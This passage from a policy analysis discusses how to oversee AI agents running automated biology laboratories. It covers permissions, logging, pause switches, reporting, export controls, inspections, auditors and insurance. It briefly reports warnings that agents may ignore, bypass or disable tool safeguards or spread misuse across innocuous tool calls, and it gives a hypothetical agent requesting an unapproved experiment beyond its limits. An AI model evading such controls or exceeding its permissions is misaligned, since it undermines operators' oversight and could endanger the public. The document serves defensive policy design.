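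Managed access also has a fairness problem. Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, established institutions over people at new institutions or in poorer countries. One interviewee recommended having a person judge the evidence instead of automated checks. That would help an honest researcher with a little-known employer, but it costs money, and some developers already struggle to keep a simple registration system running when staff leave.

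AI agents complicate oversight because they can use tools on behalf of someone who couldn't use them alone. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could manage initial interactions with biological tools, which might reduce the expertise a user needs. The study did not show that agents could design anything dangerous and recommended targeted tests of that ability.

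In its July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum describes two kinds of risk from agents with biological tools. Agents might let less skilled people use existing methods, or help experts do things that nobody can do now. For higher-risk work, the Forum suggests access restrictions, extra layers of authorisation, logging and human review. These are close to the steps described here, and it is useful that the AI industry's own association recommends them. But the brief, which the Forum calls preliminary, does not define higher-risk work or commit any company to a particular safeguard.

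In the brief's most useful point for laboratories, the Forum cites experiments by RAND to warn that an agent may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards built into a biological tool. A laboratory should therefore enforce its limits at the machines, by withholding the password or network connection an agent would need to exceed them. Blocking the agent's commands is a much stronger safeguard than telling it not to start a machine.

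Although the AI developer can restrict the model, the operator has to restrict the machines. A public authority could specify which permissions require approval. Setting up separate accounts is cheap. The larger drawback is lost research, since an agent with less freedom may find fewer good ideas. The most likely failure is that someone gives the agent a wider permission to fix an urgent problem and forgets to remove it.

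### Logs, pauses and reports

Automated laboratories already produce most of the records that an investigator would want, and in that respect they are easier to oversee than laboratories where technicians keep paper notebooks. Brockmann and colleagues explain that the software records every action, analysis and result. At Ginkgo, a screen shows the day's schedule of experiments and each robot's tasks, according to WKNO's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026).

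Those records show what the machines did, but not necessarily why. Turner wants laboratories to record who authorised the work. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* also calls for a record of which requests the system may handle, when it must refer a request to a person, which models and databases it can access, and who is accountable for releasing the results. For the start-up's project, the file would contain the original request, the reviewer's questions, the list of 40 versions, the agent's instructions and the machines' record of carrying them out.

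The operator would keep this log, and the AI developer would keep a record of the agent's activity on its own systems. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers can't monitor the whole range of biological tools, although they can watch how their agents use them. It also warns against monitoring agents the same way as chatbots, because signs of trouble may be spread over many tool calls, pieces of code and data requests, none of which looks suspicious alone.

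Logs are cheap to store but take time to read, and unless someone reads them regularly, they only help after something has gone wrong. The operator should also keep a copy of the logs where the agent can't change it.

Suppose that in the third round the start-up's agent asks for a version that isn't on the approved list. The software blocks the instruction and pauses the experiment, and an employee calls the reviewer. The agent had combined two approved versions because the results suggested the combination would be informative. The reviewer refuses the new version and lets the rest continue. Meanwhile, the drug company's experiments have run for weeks without anyone needing to step in.

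Chen also wanted his laboratory to be able to monitor and pause experiments in progress. The operator needs this power most, because it can act within seconds. The AI developer could suspend the agent's account, and a public authority could order a laboratory to stop, though probably not before the experiment had finished. Pausing can ruin samples, which gives staff a reason to hesitate. Better software reduces that risk. For example, the system in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* can resume after a hardware interruption without wasting ingredients.

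A pause can fail if nobody is on duty at night, or if the stop command goes through software that the agent controls. A physical switch solves the second problem. The laboratory also has to plan for live material while the machines are idle, because stopping an incubator or a ventilation system at the wrong moment could create a new hazard.

The last step is to report concerns. If a single blocked instruction has an innocent explanation, the laboratory probably only needs to record it in its own files. If the start-up had lied about its purpose or taken the refused experiment to another laboratory, the operator should tell the authorities. An AI developer should do the same if it sees a user planning something dangerous, because the developer might have the conversation and the laboratory only the order.

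The 2026 screening policy creates a route for reporting suspicious DNA orders, but not suspicious experiments. Monrad and colleagues say they want to develop ways of passing signs of misuse to law enforcement, which suggests that good ones don't yet exist. Reports can harm honest customers, whose unpublished work may end up in a police file because a reviewer misunderstood it. But if companies report too little, each would have only part of the evidence. Only a public authority could legally collect evidence from competing companies and compare it.

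### Customers in other countries

If the start-up were abroad, export controls might apply as well. These laws require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical information to another country. The Australia Group, whose 43 participants include the EU and all its member states, coordinates the control lists for chemical and biological weapons. Governments wrote the rules mainly for shipments, and Brockmann and colleagues show that the rules fit poorly when customers use a laboratory through a website.

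The rules clearly apply when a customer posts a listed pathogen to a foreign laboratory, and again if the laboratory posts it back. But a customer can use materials that the laboratory already stocks and receive only data.

Technical information needs a licence if it is specific and necessary for developing, producing or using a controlled product. Brockmann and colleagues think a customer's experimental instructions are unlikely to meet that test. The results might, but most would be early-stage research, which could be exempt as basic science.

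The export control lists cover some software for DNA synthesizers, but none specifically for running a cloud laboratory. Customers usually use cloud laboratory software through a browser while it stays on the provider's servers, and governments disagree about whether that counts as an export.

Export law can cover technical assistance, such as training or advice, so a laboratory might need a licence if its employees helped a customer design an experiment. An automated service doesn't fit the definition well, so the rule applies less clearly as a laboratory automates more of its work.

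Governments also have catch-all controls, which cover unlisted items if the exporter knows, or an official has warned it, that they may be destined for a weapons programme. A cloud laboratory is unlikely to know this unless someone tells it. In many countries, prosecutors must also prove that the exporter intended to break the law. The laboratory's logs would record what happened but not anyone's intent, and employees may not have been involved after the customer submitted the first instructions.

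Brockmann and colleagues recommend that officials contact cloud laboratories and explain their obligations. This is inexpensive, and a laboratory that has been briefed can't easily claim later that it didn't know the rules. The outreach would still leave out every customer in the laboratory's own country. Export controls could have some effect on a foreign weapons programme, but nobody could use them to find out whether an American AI company can operate an American start-up's machines.

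### An inspector's list

Samin asked Red Queen Bio his questions on social media, where the company had no duty to answer. An inspector could ask nearly the same questions, but would need records to check the answers against and the legal power to obtain those records.

| Samin's question | Records that would answer it | Power an inspector would need |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company have equipment that can produce viruses? | Equipment inventory, purchase and maintenance records | To enter the laboratory and compare the inventory with what is there |
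| Is it automating that equipment? | A map of the network, and a list of the software and accounts that can start each machine | To demand technical records and watch a test on a disconnected machine |
| Is it going to produce any viruses? | Approved protocols, stock records, DNA and RNA orders, machine logs | To copy records, take samples and require notice before such work starts |
| Is it going to design new viruses? | Project plans, biosafety reviews, saved designs | To examine confidential computer files, even if nobody has made the design |
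| Will it use AI to do so? | Records of what staff and agents asked the AI models to do | To obtain records from both the company and the AI developer |
| Will OpenAI or its models have access to the equipment or software? | Contracts, account permissions, login records, commands sent to the machines | To obtain the same records from both companies and compare them |

The first two questions are the easiest. An inspector could probably answer them in a day or two, and the answers would change only when the company bought or connected equipment. "Equipment that can produce viruses" needs a clearer definition, though, because it could include what is found in any ordinary biology department. The inspector would learn more by finding out which machines an AI system can start.

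Records alone can't show that a laboratory has never made a virus, because a company could leave the work out of its files. An inspector therefore needs the power to take samples and test them. The congressional committee that investigated the Reedley warehouse criticised the CDC for failing to take and test samples there. Testing also protects an honest company, because a clean result is better evidence than the company's own statement that it never makes dangerous pathogens.

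The power to examine designs would be the most controversial. Red Queen Bio's files may contain both its most valuable ideas and its list of AI-enabled threats, and a government copy could also be stolen. Inspectors could instead read the files on the company's premises and take away only their conclusions. The 2026 research policy deliberately excludes most purely computational work, so Congress would have to decide whether to treat the design of a new virus differently.

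OpenAI has publicly described one project in which Red Queen Bio's scientists carried out GPT-5's suggestions by hand. Account permissions would show whether any OpenAI model could have sent commands directly to the machines, and the machines' logs would show whether one did. Both matter because a model could have had access without using it. Checking the two companies' records against each other would make it harder for either to leave something out.

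US officials already have some of these powers over laboratories that register to work with select agents. They have no general power to inspect other private laboratories for dangerous biology and would need a new law to get it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in, and the same rule would probably apply here. An agency could get such a warrant without evidence of a crime by showing that it was following a reasonable inspection plan.

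Four of Samin's questions are about future events, which existing records can't settle. An inspector might find in March that no AI system has access to any important machine, but that finding could be out of date by April because an engineer has installed an update. A law could therefore require the company to notify the authority before it makes viruses, designs new ones or gives an AI system control of a listed machine. The company would have to send a notice only when one of these activities was about to change, and the next inspection would show whether it had told the truth.

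## Who should enforce the rules

If Congress barred AI systems from starting certain laboratory machines until a named person had approved the plan, someone would have to check that laboratories obeyed. The government could send its own inspectors or license private auditors. It could also make laboratories pay for any harm they cause and require them to carry insurance, in the hope that insurers would refuse to cover careless ones.

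The choice of enforcer matters most when a check finds a problem, such as an engineer letting an AI agent run a DNA synthesizer unsupervised. An agency inspector could order the laboratory to disconnect the agent that day, if the law gave inspectors that power. An auditor could withhold a certificate and phone the agency. An insurer could cancel the policy, but it would usually have to give notice, and the agent could keep working during the notice period.

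| | Government agency | Licensed auditors | Insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows pathogens and threats, but struggles to hire AI specialists | Can pay industry salaries and specialise | Skilled at pricing common losses; few know biology |
| Access to confidential facts | Can demand records and see intelligence reports | See what the law or their contract allows | See what the applicant discloses, but can refuse cover if it discloses too little |
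| Independence from the firm | Takes no business from the firm, though staff may want jobs in industry | Weak if the firm chooses and pays its auditor | Lose money if the firm has an accident, but want to keep the customer |
| Speed | Slow to write rules, quick in an emergency | Quick to add staff and change methods | Can change terms when a policy comes up for renewal |
| Power to stop work | Direct, if Congress grants it | Only what the government delegates | Indirect, and only where cover is compulsory |

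### Licensed auditors

The Belfer Center prefers private auditors working under public rules. It takes the idea from the economist Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would decide what results it wanted, then license private firms to set detailed requirements, test companies against them and fine those that failed. Companies would have to buy the audits, which should attract investors to the auditing business.

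The Belfer Center designed this market for the developers of the most advanced AI models, and it recommends a federal licence for laboratory equipment. But its main argument for the market applies to laboratories too. Few people understand both AI agents and biology, and industry often pays them far more than a government can. A private audit firm could match those salaries and send the same team to many laboratories.

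Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero (2025) reach a similar view in *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, runs its biological tests in-house, and they doubt it could do so for a large number of models without delaying the models' release. They want CAISI to write biosecurity standards and NIST to accredit outside evaluators, who would certify companies that met the standards. A certified company could show a court that it had followed good practice, which would probably protect it from many lawsuits.

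The public would lose little from that protection in the case of a pandemic. In the earlier liability example, the threat of being sued gave a start-up with $15 million an incentive of only $150 a year to prevent one. But after a smaller accident, such as infecting one neighbour, a laboratory could probably afford to pay compensation, and a certificate might leave the neighbour without it.

The biggest weakness of private auditing is that companies prefer lenient auditors. The Belfer Center compares the danger to that posed by the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which depended on fees from the issuers whose securities they rated. Hopkins and colleagues similarly expect AI developers to seek out the least demanding certifier under SB 813, a California bill that would have courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care.

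The Belfer Center proposes that companies fund the system without choosing or directly paying their auditors. There is some evidence that this works. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid the auditors from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became much less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limits, and the factories cut their pollution.

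A government could copy this for laboratories. Each company would pay a fee to an agency, which would pick the auditor and send its own inspectors to recheck one audit in ten. An auditor who hid problems at one laboratory would have a 10% chance of facing a recheck there, rising to a 65% chance of facing at least one recheck if the auditor hid problems at ten.

Random assignment needs several competent audit firms, though, and only a handful of companies are known to let AI systems direct biology experiments, which might be enough work for only one audit firm. The government would then have licensed a monopoly, and it might do better to hire the auditors itself.

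### What insurers could do

NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* argues that liability and insurance influence behaviour well before anything goes wrong. An insurer can charge a careful laboratory less, or refuse to cover one that lets an AI agent order its own materials. Insurers selling AI policies often run simulations to see how often a system makes mistakes, which Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* calls a de facto audit. The Belfer Center says insurers may be less tempted than specialist regulators to seek jobs at the firms they check, because insurers' expertise is in pricing risk.

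Insurance can also make firms less careful, since someone else will pay for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to counter it by making customers pay part of each loss, inspecting the premises, and refusing claims from customers who broke the policy's conditions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* weighs these two effects against each other and finds cases where each was stronger. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others have underpriced risks to gain customers or encouraged box-ticking.

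Cristian Trout, who wrote that article, works for an AI insurance start-up, though it did not fund the research. He concludes that insurers can help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a firm's customers, because the market does little to punish the carelessness that causes them. But he doesn't expect the AI industry to develop a suitable insurance system without government intervention. He argues that governments would have to require the largest developers to insure against catastrophes, and encourage them to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. He would also ban a company from meeting the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only that company.

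The law would also have to decide who pays for any harm. NTI notes that the AI developer knows what its model can do, the researcher knows the purpose of the project, and the laboratory controls the experiment, but none of them has the full picture. If an agent at a cloud laboratory caused an outbreak, the insurers of all three might spend years blaming each other. The victims could live in several countries, and it might be unclear which country's courts should hear the case.

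Today, ordinary tort law would determine who pays for harm caused by AI-operated laboratory equipment. Ramakrishnan observes that tort law largely governs the most advanced AI by default because so little regulation applies in advance. Legislators could make the outcome more predictable by requiring one party to pay regardless of fault, an approach Trout thinks works well with insurance. The laboratory operator is a reasonable choice because it can disconnect the machines. It could then demand safeguards from the AI developer as a condition of doing business.

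Red Queen Bio's founders borrowed ideas from catastrophe insurance and asked governments for market incentives like those in other safety-critical industries, mainly to find a way to pay for defences. If AI companies had to bear the cost of a possible pandemic, they would have a reason to fund an antibody that would make it less deadly.

This is a sensible way to raise money, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for inspecting Red Queen Bio. An insurer that relied on the company's antibodies to reduce its losses might want to know how the company's laboratory worked. The founders haven't proposed that insurers inspect it.

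### Pricing a loss that has never happened

A risk has to meet several conditions before an insurer can sensibly cover it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists six, including that losses happen by chance, that the insurer can estimate their probability and size, and that the largest possible loss is limited. Car accidents meet these conditions well because insurers see so many of them, but a pandemic caused by an AI-run laboratory would not.

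Suppose an insurer covered 1,000 such laboratories for ten years and none of them caused a pandemic. By the statistical rule used earlier for long safe records, the insurer could be 95% confident that the yearly risk at each laboratory was below 3 in 10,000. But it couldn't tell whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. If a pandemic costs $10 trillion, the expected yearly loss per laboratory is $100 million at the higher risk and $1 million at the lower.

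No insurer could pay $10 trillion, so any policy would have a much lower limit. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times. If a laboratory with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a pandemic each year bought a policy with that limit, the insurer's expected payout would be $500 a year. Persuading the laboratory to halve its risk would save the insurer $250 a year, which wouldn't pay for an inspector's visit. The insurer would therefore have almost as little reason to prevent a pandemic as the start-up had.

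A $10 billion policy would raise the expected payout to $100,000 a year, enough to make some inspection worthwhile. But the insurer would need $10 billion available in case it had to pay. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer would have to pay them $500 million a year, or $5 million for each of 100 laboratories. That is fifty times the expected payout. Red Queen Bio would have spent its entire first funding round on premiums in three years. Halving its risk would lower its annual premium only from about $5.1 million to $5.05 million, so it would save little by being more careful.

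Those figures are invented, and they make insurance look better than it should by assuming that a pandemic would produce one claim. Artzt and deVadoss explain in *Agentic AI and the law* that insurance depends on largely independent losses, so that premiums from many customers can pay the claims of a few. A pandemic causes claims everywhere at once. Leader's Edge's *Moving Backward on Biodefense?* (2025) reports that US health insurance claims rose 56% between June 2020 and June 2024, adding $182 billion in costs. An insurer that paid for the laboratory's mistake might have to pay hospitals at the same time.

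AI can also link losses that used to be separate, because the same faulty model might be running in many laboratories. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways AI could make losses accumulate across different kinds of insurance. *The coverage gap* cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company but is much more worried about one failure that leads to thousands of claims. The largest AI developers would like to buy billions of dollars of liability cover, but George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told reporters that such cover doesn't exist.

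*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) discusses three ways to find more money: a mutual insurer for the leading AI companies, a rule that spreads unpaid liability across the industry, and catastrophe bonds. Investors who buy a catastrophe bond earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The bond's price might show how likely investors think the disaster is. But a bond that paid out only for a laboratory accident would require proof of where the outbreak began, and scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19.

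Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when no insurer would accept unlimited liability for a nuclear accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what a nuclear operator could owe and put government money behind the private insurance. The Belfer Center suggests a version for AI in which firms would pay up to a threshold and the government would protect them above it, provided they had followed the rules. An official or auditor would still have to check whether they had followed them. Nuclear plants have both insurance and federal inspectors stationed on site, so the precedent doesn't suggest that insurers can replace a regulator.

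Insurers also need a standard for what counts as a safe laboratory. At a London meeting in June 2018, private companies told NTI that no international standards existed for assessing the risks of dual-use experiments. NTI concluded that insurers were unlikely to impose requirements until people agreed on such standards. It planned a working group for 2019, and in October 2026 it was still calling for biosecurity experts, lawyers and insurers to meet. Insurers can do more about fires, spoiled samples and injured staff, where they can learn from past claims.

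### The government's record

People who distrust direct supervision can point to the 2026 screening policy. It came out 15 months late, and NTI notes that NIST's duties under it are "subject to the availability of funding". A later administration can revise it, and it calls for a review at least every four years. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that the Trump administration's proposed budget cuts threaten both NIST and CAISI. According to Hopkins, staff and budget cuts have also stalled biosecurity work at the health department. Epstein and colleagues write that the last two administrations have both been willing to enforce screening standards but have found it difficult to follow through.

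The government has also made dangerous mistakes in its own laboratories. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the Defense Department shipped live anthrax for years to laboratories in several states and other countries. The Army laboratory that prepared the samples, at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, believed it had killed the bacteria with radiation. In 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found that its sample could still grow. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. The Army had missed the problem despite having plenty of money and expertise, and federal inspectors had missed it too.

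These failures are weaker evidence for private auditors than they seem. Officials would have to write the goals for an audit market, license the audit firms and check their work, so that system could easily have been 15 months late too. If a president created it by executive order, the next one could abolish it. A law would make either system harder to abolish. Congress could also fund an agency with fees from the laboratories, much as drug companies' fees pay for a large part of the FDA's drug reviews.

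The Defense Department ran the laboratory in the anthrax case, so its mistake is better evidence about operators than about regulators. Skilled people with a defensive purpose were wrong for years about whether their samples were alive. They needed an outsider to test the samples, and that outsider could work for a government or a company.

Inspections under the Select Agent Program have a mixed record, but they have led to action. In 2007 the CDC suspended work with select agents at Texas A&M University after the university failed to report that a worker had been infected. In 2019 it stopped such work for several months at Fort Detrick, the Army's main biodefence laboratory, partly because of problems with wastewater treatment. An auditor paid by the Army would have been unlikely to do that.

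The programme's independence and priorities are more doubtful. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the programme was not fully independent, because the CDC and the Department of Agriculture also run laboratories that it regulates. The two agencies had reduced the conflict by inspecting each other's laboratories. Outside experts also told the auditors that inspectors spent a lot of time counting vials and reading records when other activities carried more risk. Counting vials would not reveal whether an AI agent had permission to run any machine in the building.

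A new inspection service needn't be large. If two inspectors spent a week at each of 200 private laboratories every year, the visits would take 2,000 working days, or about ten people's time. At $250,000 a person, including overheads, this would cost $2.5 million a year. These figures might grow, since *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* puts the share of American human pathogen research without federal funding at about 25%. Hiring even three inspectors who can examine an AI agent's permissions may be harder than funding the other seven.

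A combination of government and private enforcement therefore seems better than either alone. An agency could keep the power to enter a laboratory, demand records and stop work, while choosing and paying licensed auditors to do the technical tests. This would bring in the expertise that the Belfer Center wants from private firms without letting those firms decide whom to fine.

### Capture and the cost to small firms

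Regulatory capture happens when a regulator starts to serve the companies it is supposed to oversee. It doesn't require bribery. An auditor who wants a job at one of those companies next year may choose not to press an awkward question. The Belfer Center worries about this in both public agencies and private audit firms, because both would draw on the same small group of specialists. It wants these specialists to be paid well and restricted in which jobs they can take afterwards.

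Those restrictions would also have to cover investors. An expert in AI agents might hope to work at OpenAI, Red Queen Bio's lead investor, so an auditor with no interest in a job at Red Queen Bio could still prefer not to upset OpenAI.

Large companies may also support rules that small competitors can't afford. Vice President J.D. Vance and David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, have both made this argument about AI companies' calls for regulation. CSIS replies that biological weapons are a special case, and that even Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who usually opposes AI rules, accepts that they need attention. That is a good reply to people who doubt the danger, but it doesn't address Vance's point about who can afford to comply.

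A $50,000 audit would cost 0.14% of the $36 million that Red Queen Bio has raised, but 5% of a smaller company's $1 million. The government could scale the fee to company size and waive it for companies whose AI systems can't start any listed machine. The Belfer Center wants AI developers' duties to increase with their models' capabilities and risks, and the same approach would suit laboratories. For DNA screening, Hopkins recommends clear public standards from NIST and a competitive market in screening services, so that small suppliers don't have to build their own systems.

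### State rules and moves abroad

States could act before Congress does, as California has on DNA screening. Hopkins and colleagues fear a patchwork of state AI laws and want Congress to override a narrow set of them, including those on biosecurity. Their concern makes sense for an AI developer or a DNA supplier with customers in fifty states. It applies less to laboratory inspections, because a laboratory is in one state and would mostly have to satisfy that state's inspectors. A company could move to a more lenient state, which is a good argument for a national minimum. But if Congress overrode the state laws before setting that minimum, no one would be required to inspect laboratories.

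Companies might also send work abroad. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* warns that compulsory screening in one country may lead customers to cheaper foreign suppliers that don't screen. As DNA gets cheaper and labour more expensive, suppliers find it harder to absorb the cost of human review. Governments can keep some customers from leaving by requiring publicly funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, as the United States now does.

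Hopkins expects the American market to have the opposite effect. American buyers make about 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, but Hopkins estimates that US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders, because foreign suppliers want American customers. BGI, one of China's largest suppliers, already attests that it screens orders, although China has no national policy requiring screening. The European Union's proposal would add pressure from another large market through audits and fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

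This argument is much stronger for DNA than for laboratories. A foreign DNA supplier has to ship a product to its American customers, and the law can make the sale conditional on screening. But a foreign laboratory can run an experiment and email the results, and American inspectors have no right to enter it just because a customer in the United States received them.

The United States would still have some influence over foreign laboratories. The FDA already sets standards for the laboratory safety studies that drug companies submit, including studies done abroad, and Congress could require these companies to prove that any AI-run laboratory used to develop a new drug had passed an audit. American AI developers could also refuse to let their agents operate uncertified laboratories. Neither measure would affect a foreign laboratory that used a freely downloadable model and never sought to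 sell a drug in America.

How many companies would leave depends on what the rules required. Moving a laboratory requires a new building, new permits and often new staff, so few companies would do it to avoid a $50,000 audit. Many would probably move if every experiment had to wait six weeks for federal approval.
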